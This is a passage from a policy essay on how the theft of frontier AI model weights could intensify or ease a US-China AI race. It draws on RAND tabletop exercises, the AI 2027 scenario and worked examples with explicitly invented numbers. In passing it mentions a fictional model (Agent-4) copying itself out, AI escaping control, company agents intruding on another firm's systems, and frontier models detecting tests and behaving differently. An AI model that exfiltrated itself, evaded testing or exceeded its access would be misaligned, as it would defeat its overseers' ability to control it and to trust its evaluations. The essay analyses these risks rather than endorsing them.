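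The same difficulty would arise after a theft. If China took the weights, officials might choose sanctions, but if a criminal took them, officials would want China's help in finding the copies. If the model had copied itself, as Agent-4 eventually does in the later scenario, punishing a foreign government would be a serious mistake. An intrusion by a company's own agents, like the one by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, could at first look like the work of a state. Players in the exercise got an answer after one turn, whereas investigators never established who gave China the W-88 information.

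In another RAND scenario, criminals steal a European developer's model. Criminals don't have a research programme, so the theft would leave the race between the United States and China largely unchanged. The main tasks would be to warn possible victims, trace the copies and arrest the thieves. Even governments that distrust each other might cooperate on these tasks.

Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) ran ten exercises, described in *Infinite Potential*, with 119 officials, analysts and specialists about a pandemic caused by the accidental escape of an AI-designed virus. The scenario doesn't begin with a theft, but a thief running a model without safeguards could cause a similar accident.

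*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) describes exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France, where 15 to 20 senior officials in each country played cabinet members. RAND Europe, the British AI Security Institute and the Canadian institute Mila developed the exercises together. These governments would probably be bystanders to the theft of an American model. In *AI 2027*, the United States tells its allies almost nothing until August, and European leaders demand a pause when they discover in October what OpenBrain has built. Allies could therefore push Washington towards talks after a theft, provided they knew about it.

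### How much such evidence is worth

A written scenario can show that a chain of events is possible if its assumptions hold, but not that it is likely, because the writers choose every step. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain notices the theft immediately, nobody doubts who did it, and the thief has a single unified laboratory ready to use the copy. If AI Futures Project had left OpenBrain unaware of this theft, as it did with the second theft a year later, the president would have had nothing to retaliate against. The 25 exercises behind the story don't solve this problem, since the writers decided what to take from them.

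RAND's games avoid part of this problem because players are free to disagree with the designers. RAND also ran the same crisis with several groups in both Two Moonshots and Robot Insurgency, which shows which conclusions depend on who is playing. But RAND invites the players, the designers choose the crisis, and fictional staff offer the options. The players never answer to voters, shareholders or a real president. None of the four runs of Robot Insurgency included a company deciding whether to shorten its tests, which it could do long before the Principals Committee met.

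Smith and colleagues at RAND use the games to find out what information officials would want and what they would need to prepare. They are leaving judgements about the best policy until they have run each scenario many more times. Girven, one of the RAND researchers behind the series, describes the exercises as a source of structured feedback in a field that is still mostly speculative.

On that understanding, the finding about attribution is fairly strong. Players across the four runs knew too little to choose, and that doesn't depend on how well they acted their parts. The findings about harshness are weaker because nothing real is at stake, as in other war games. Players may recommend cyberattacks or restraint more freely than a president could.

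Stories can influence the officials whose behaviour they try to predict. Vice President JD Vance read *AI 2027*, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). The blogger se gyges argues in *se gyges response to ai 2027* that the thriller plot about China overwhelms the safety message, and that the piece failed completely if it was meant to make the White House take a pause seriously. An official who remembered mainly the theft and the two-month gap could well decide to hurry. In July 2026 the *AI 2027* group proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040 by slowing research, making laboratories more open and spreading power among more companies and countries, but Axios doesn't report whether Vance has read that proposal.

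### The plans that players wanted

Smith and colleagues expect American policy on advanced AI to develop mostly through crises, because nobody knows enough to legislate for everything beforehand. Officials can therefore prepare mainly by making plans. Players in Robot Insurgency wanted a detailed response plan regardless of who was behind the attack, and said that the United States had neither thought one through nor built the means to carry it out.

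They asked for three things in particular:

- **A plan for infected systems.** Players wanted to be able to find compromised computers and robots, track them and shut them down.
- **Fast analysis of AI models.** Officials would need to judge how dangerous a model was and whether it was responsible for an attack. Most of the people who can do this work for AI companies, and the government would depend on the owners of the affected networks for information.
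- **Tougher infrastructure.** Players wanted secure communications and backup systems that would keep working during a large cyberattack.

The last two would also help after a theft. Shutting down infected systems would not, because the stolen copy would be running on the thief's own computers. Anyone planning for a theft would also have to decide, for example, how certain officials must be before they accuse a government, who tells the developer if the evidence is secret, and whether the developer must finish its safety tests before releasing its next model. They would also have to decide who contacts the thief's government if the developer has found a dangerous fault in the stolen model.

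In *AI 2027*, the White House doesn't draw up contingency plans until August, six months after the theft. One would take computing power from other American companies and give it to OpenBrain, and another would attack Chinese data centres. A much smaller group of officials considers what to do if an AI escapes. Diplomats consider a treaty, but most of the government would rather increase the American lead. By then officials are focused on winning, and their most developed plans are the ones that would help them win.

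The Super Intelligence Force could include a plan for responding to the theft of model weights in its report, due in February 2027.

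## Does the response feed the race more than the theft itself?

Anyone writing such a plan would need to know which damage to prevent. The thief's use of the model feeds a race, which is the direct effect. The victim's actions after learning of the theft can also feed a race or ease one, which is the response effect. Stronger security and tighter chip controls limit the direct effect. The response effect depends largely on the victim's own managers and officials, so a plan could probably do more about it.

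### Separating the two effects

How much the thief gains depends on whether its copy works, but the victim responds according to whether it believes the copy works. Because that belief may be wrong, there are four cases.

| | The victim suspects nothing | The victim believes a rival has its model |
|---|---|---|
| The rival has a usable copy | Direct effect only | Both effects |
| The rival has no usable copy | Neither effect | Response effect only |

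A rival may have no usable copy because the file it took was incomplete, it lacks the chips to run the model, or nobody stole anything. A developer that found an intruder near its weights but had no logs could not easily tell whether a rival had a usable copy. American officials were in a similar position in February 1950, when they asked for a larger hydrogen bomb programme partly because Fuchs had passed on a design that turned out not to work.

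A theft's direct effect is the difference it would make to the race if nobody noticed it. The response effect is any further change after the victim finds out. In a false alarm, nothing was stolen, so the victim's response causes the whole change.

### A worked example

This example uses invented numbers. A leader and a rival are each building a powerful new model. The leader could release its model in month 0 with no safety work, but it plans to do four months of safety work and release in month 4. The rival will be ready in month 6, after whatever testing it chooses to do, so the leader is six months ahead. The rival then steals the leader's current model, uses it to speed up its own work, and cuts the lead to two months.

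| What happens | Leader releases | Rival releases | Who is first | Leader's safety time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No theft | Month 4 | Month 6 | Leader, by two months | Four months |
| Theft, and the leader never learns of it | Month 4 | Month 2 | Thief, by two months | Four months |
| Theft, and the leader learns and rushes | Month 1 | Month 2 | Leader, by one month | One month |
| False alarm, and the leader rushes | Month 1 | Month 6 | Leader, by five months | One month |

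Which effect is larger depends on the measure. The theft moves the arrival of the first model from month 4 to month 2, and the response moves it to month 1, so the theft has twice the effect on timing. But only the response reduces the leader's safety time, from four months to one. Even then, if the thief would have tested for less than a month, the leader's rushed model is still more thoroughly tested than the thief's.

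In the false alarm, the leader gives up the same three months for no reason. It would have come first anyway.

About a month of the lost testing time comes from not knowing the thief's progress. If the leader knew the thief would be ready in month 2, it could test for nearly two months and still release first. Because the thief might be faster than expected, the leader cuts its testing to one month.

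The timing of the discovery also matters. If the leader finds out six weeks after month 0, it has already done six weeks of testing and can release at once, two weeks before the thief. If it finds out at month 2 or later, it can no longer release first, though it may still hurry to catch up.

The loss could also be larger than three months, because the thief can speed up too. Suppose the thief's schedule includes a month of testing. If it sees the leader rushing and skips that month, it will be ready in month 1, at the same time as the leader. To stay ahead, the leader then has to give up part of the only month it had kept.

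### Lockdown, sabotage and a deal

The leader has other options besides skipping its tests. The next table continues the example and assumes that the leader knows about the theft.

| Response | Leader releases | Thief releases | Who is first | Leader's safety time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six weeks of repairs while testing continues | Month 1.5 | Month 2 | Leader, by two weeks | Six weeks |
| Six weeks of repairs, then a month of testing | Month 2.5 | Month 2 | Thief, by two weeks | One month |
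| Sabotage that delays the thief by three months | Month 4 | Month 5 | Leader, by one month | Four months |
| A deal in which the thief waits three months | Month 4 | Month 5 | Leader, by one month | Four months |

The effect of a lockdown could depend on whether the test team can keep working. If testers can carry on while engineers secure the network, a leader that makes repairs gets two more weeks of safety work than one that rushes, and it still comes first. If the repairs tie up the testers' computers, the leader comes second unless it cuts its testing to less than two weeks.

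Skipping the repairs would leave the new model open to a second theft, but six weeks would not be enough for strong protection either. AI Lab Watch, a blog that follows AI companies' safety plans, has gathered from conversations with security specialists that a developer would need about two years to protect itself from the most capable states, and that going faster would probably cost too much. It advises companies to prepare to switch on such protection quickly, starting with the security work that AI will not soon be able to speed up.

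Successful sabotage would let the leader keep its full four months, but Dean's forecast for *AI 2027* gives little reason to expect success so early. He forecasts a 3 per cent slowdown two months after the theft, which would delay this thief by about two days. The leader would also need to know whether the attack had worked, because if it went back to its original schedule after a failed attack, the thief would win by two months.

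In the table, a deal has the same result as successful sabotage. The thief might accept a deal because it comes second by a month either way. If it refuses, the leader rushes and releases a model with one month of safety work. If it agrees, the leader does four months of safety work, which makes both sides less likely to suffer an accident. But the thief could break its promise while the leader was testing, and release in month 2.

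Supporters of racing treat this situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side should race whatever the other does. *Against racing to AGI* rejects that view but leaves open whether a state should race if it is certain that its opponent will. Discovering a theft would push the victim towards that certainty.

### Would better security make a race worse?

There is a respectable argument that better security would intensify a race, although most people who worry about stolen models assume it would ease one. If nobody could protect a model, the country that built the most powerful AI would not be its only owner for long, because its rivals could steal it. Winning would then bring less advantage and losing would do less harm, so both sides would have less reason to hurry than if their models were secure.

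*Hot Take*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that if anyone could steal any model, nobody would invest much in building one, except perhaps as philanthropy. But if theft were impossible, the post argues, the first company or country to build human-level AI could dominate all the others, so everyone would have a huge incentive to be first.

The simplified version of Roussel and colleagues' model gives this argument some support. In that version, a joint pause holds only if a catastrophe is more than 2.3 times as bad as a safe win is good. If theft reduces the value of winning from 1 to 0.8 and raises the value of losing from 0 to 0.3, the threshold falls to about 0.9, so states would keep to the pause even if they considered a catastrophe much less bad.

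*Hot Take* also contains the best evidence against its own argument. OpenAI had just raised $40 billion with the stated aim of building human-level AI, even though states could almost certainly steal models from the largest developers. The writer found this puzzling. Investors have since put in even more money, as Anthropic's record share sale showed. Anthropic had openly stated, in an earlier version of its safety policy quoted by AI Lab Watch, that its security was not meant to stop state programmes that specifically targeted the company.

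Investors may not have thought about theft, or they may reason that a spy agency won't take the developer's customers. Either way, weak security does little to slow companies down. Weak security might discourage a government funding a state project to dominate its rivals, because a theft would destroy the advantage it was paying for.

### Security that comes after the theft

The order of events may matter more than the level of security. Suppose a company builds a commercial model that makes its AI research ten times faster, but guards it poorly, and China steals it almost immediately. The American government then secures the laboratory, so China cannot steal the next model. But the stolen model has already made China's own research much faster, so the United States races towards AI far more intelligent than people to stay ahead.

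Weak security did not discourage the company in this story, because the company expected to profit anyway. Strong security then made first place worth having again, just after the theft had brought the rival close. If security had been strong from the start, the United States would have had a stronger negotiating position and a longer lead to use for safety work. If it had stayed weak, the United States would at least have known that it could not keep a lead.

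The company's repairs might slow the race for a while, but the pause would come too early. A developer would do better to pause when it has a model that is powerful enough to be dangerous and useful enough to help with safety work.

How hard the two sides would race depends on how many chips the thief has, or how many the victim believes it has. Suppose the stolen model can automate 90 per cent of AI research, and the victim expects to reach superintelligence from there in two steps of four months each. If the thief has a fifth as many chips as the victim, each step should take it 20 months. On these estimates, the victim would finish in eight months and the thief in 40, so the victim could spend more than two years on safety and still be first.

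But the victim can't be sure of its estimates. If it fears that the thief might need only five months for each step, the thief could finish in ten months, leaving the victim two months to spare. Without the theft, the thief would have needed at least another 12 months to build a comparable model, and the victim would have had at least 14 months to spare. (These numbers are only illustrative.) A cautious victim would therefore give up a year of safety time to guard against an outcome it thinks unlikely. That might be too cautious, because if a thief with a fifth of the chips could finish each step in five months, the steps would probably be easier for the victim as well.

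AI Lab Watch estimates that AI that made a company's employees ten times faster would make overall progress only about three times faster, because computing power matters more than labour. A thief short of chips would get a smaller speedup, so the victim would have less reason to panic.

### Whether spying can calm a race

Another argument for weak laboratory security is that spying reduces uncertainty. Suppose two states have equally good models, but each thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the other is far ahead. If being behind would be a disaster, both will spend more just in case, and each will spend more again when it sees the other's spending rise. If each could see the other's best model, both would know they were level. The superpowers had some of this reassurance during the Cold War, when they could count each other's missiles.

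The comparison with missiles fails in two ways. A spy who copies a rival's model gives their own state the model, whereas counting a rival's warheads doesn't give a state any warheads. Unlike a warhead, a strong enough model can also help build its successor. A state that has thousands of warheads gains little from building more, but a state that held a model capable of research and chose not to use it could give its rival a large advantage. Leaders who believe this will use whatever they have stolen.

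A theft would also calm only one side, because the thief would know exactly how good the victim's model was, while the victim would know only that the thief had it. The Oxford model of AI races gives another reason to doubt that a theft would calm the race. In that model, more knowledge about the teams' strengths raises the risk when they turn out to be closely matched.

A developer could instead let a rival government test its best model without handing over the weights. This would give the rival some of the reassurance that theft would, but its testers couldn't be sure that the model was the developer's strongest or that the developer hadn't weakened it for the test.

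### What the thief took

The balance between the two effects would be different if the victim lost its training methods instead of its weights. Someone who learns a method at a party or from a former employee leaves no file transfer for investigators to find. The victim would probably never know, so no one would respond, and the whole effect on the race would come from the thief's better research.

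Aschenbrenner considers these secrets the larger prize. He argues in *Situational Awareness* that developers need to protect their methods years before the weights of human-level AI, because they are working out the methods for building it now. He expects that within a few years the secrets will matter more than a cluster ten or even a hundred times larger. RAND's figures suggest a smaller benefit. On the trend they describe, a laboratory would have to be more than two years behind to gain as much from current methods as from ten times the chips.

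Aschenbrenner expected a jump that a steady trend would miss, above all from new uses of reinforcement learning. The jump came, but it didn't stay secret for long. OpenAI released its first model trained this way in September 2024, and DeepSeek had a comparable one by the following January.

A shortage of chips would limit the research a thief could do with a stolen model, but the theft could still be dangerous. A group that wanted instructions for a biological weapon would need the model only briefly and on a small number of chips. The theft might not intensify a race at all, yet the weapon could kill a great many people. The best response would be to strengthen hospitals and laboratories and warn other governments, which has little to do with racing.

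### Whether the race was already at full speed

The leader in the example can respond by cutting safety time only because it had planned enough to cut. Suppose an American competitor was already so close that the leader had planned just one month of safety work. The leader would then release in month 1 with or without the theft. The theft would still bring the rival's model forward by four months, but the response effect would be zero.

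In practice, developers have committed to little delay that they could drop after a theft. Anthropic's postponement of a training run and its 14-day wait before using a new model for research total about two months. Developers also test models before release, but they rarely commit to how long that testing will last. If they adopted the longer waits that Amodei recommends, they would be safer in normal times but would have more delay to drop after a theft.

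The thief may not have been racing. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that China does not yet seem determined to race to superintelligence, and they urge the United States not to provoke it. If China stole a model mainly for hacking and for use in its factories, the theft would have little direct effect on a race to superintelligence. But if American leaders took the theft as proof that China was racing and announced a crash programme, they might start the race by convincing Chinese leaders that they needed a crash programme too.

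American officials could present a crash programme as a way of gaining time for safety. *Import AI 468* (Clark, 2026), a newsletter by one of Anthropic's founders, summarises 23 policy ideas, in seven categories, for AI that automates AI research. One category is extending the American lead to give the country more time to manage the risks, and another is keeping international cooperation possible. After a theft the two could conflict, since a rival that saw the United States speeding up would see little sense in talks about slowing down. The fastest way to extend the lead would also be to skip the safety work it was supposed to allow.

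Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, argues that governments gain little by giving up safety rules for speed, because advantages in AI disappear within months. He cites the performance gap between American and Chinese models, which shrank from 9 to 2 per cent in 13 months. Measurements from 2026 still put the best Chinese models roughly four to eight months behind, a lead short enough to support his point.

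*Against racing to AGI* adds that a country might need to be far ahead to dominate the others. Very advanced AI could overwhelm a rival that had only today's models, but not necessarily a rival one step behind. Since states can steal models, nobody is likely to get far enough ahead. On that view, the leader in the example loses little if the thief beats it by two months, and sacrificing three months of safety work to prevent that would be foolish.

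This reasoning is weaker if AI speeds up its own development, because two months might then be worth years of ordinary research. The actual value of a lead also matters less than the value the victim's leaders think it has. Officials who think the first country to build superintelligence will rule the world will not be reassured by an argument that it probably won't.

### How hard alignment is

Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend. Nobody knows how much work it will take to align a model more capable than people, and the harm from a rushed response depends heavily on how much is needed.

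Suppose the leader cuts safety work on its new model from four months to one, and the model needs a fixed amount of that work to be safe. If one month is enough, the cut doesn't make the model any less safe. If the model needs between one and four months, the cut leads the leader to release an unsafe model instead of a safe one. If it needs more than four months, the leader would have released an unsafe model either way.

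The leader doesn't know how much extra safety work its model needs, so it has to think in probabilities. Suppose there is a 60 per cent chance that the model needs none, a 10 per cent chance that it needs up to a month, a 15 per cent chance that it needs between one and four months, spread evenly, and a 15 per cent chance that it needs longer. The risk of disaster is then 40 per cent with no safety work, 30 per cent with one month, 25 per cent with two and 15 per cent with four. Suppose also that the thief's model would need the same amount of work, and that only the first model matters, because its owner can stop the others. Without a theft, the leader does four months of work and still comes first, so the risk is 15 per cent.

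| Thief's own safety work | Risk if the leader never learns | Risk if the leader learns and rushes | Direct effect | Response effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 30% | 25 points more | 10 points less |
| One month | 30% | 30% | 15 points more | None |
| Two months | 25% | 30% | 10 points more | 5 points more |

In this example the thief does more harm than the response in every row, and discovering the theft reduces the risk if the thief is careless. But in the earlier example from the Oxford model, where the thief was careful and the leader became reckless, the theft added 10 points of risk and its discovery added another 50. Both examples use invented numbers, so neither shows which effect would really be larger, but in both the response does harm if it replaces a fairly careful thief with a less careful victim.

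The assumption that only the first model matters is also doubtful. If the leader can't stop a careless thief from finishing a model, that model is dangerous whenever it arrives. In that case, the leader gains no safety by finishing first, and its rush may produce another poorly tested model.

Supporters of fast development argue that lost safety time may matter less than it seems, because researchers need capable models to study and can use them as assistants. A leader that reaches the next model sooner therefore also gets better tools for making it safe. *Against racing to AGI* replies that if development runs twice as fast, a newer model replaces each one in half the time, so researchers learn less from it. Much safety research also consists of finding out whether a model is dangerous, which is of little use to a developer that will carry on regardless.

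Researchers disagree widely about the danger. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 40 per cent of AI researchers saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. They also quote a review from that year that found it hard to be extremely confident either that such systems threaten human survival or that they don't. Frontier models can now often detect when someone is testing them, and they sometimes behave differently when they do. A month of tests may therefore reveal less than the leader thinks.

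The lost months matter even if alignment is easy. *Against racing to AGI* lists five ways advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, and only one involves a system escaping human control. Someone could use an obedient system to seize power, or a state could start a war to stop its rival from getting one. A series of disruptions could wear down a society until it collapses. People could also hand over more and more decisions to machines because anyone who refused would lose to competitors. Better engineering alone can't prevent these outcomes. Preventing them also takes laws, institutions and agreements between governments, and legislatures can't triple their pace to keep up with laboratories that do.

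If alignment is very hard and needs, say, two years of work, neither the leader's original six-month lead nor the two months left after the theft would be enough to make the model safe. Only an agreement with the rival could provide enough time, with or without a theft. The response would then matter mostly for its effect on the chance of such an agreement. A crash programme would make one harder to reach. The leader would lose little by approaching the thief's government, because it could not have solved the problem alone even with its old lead.
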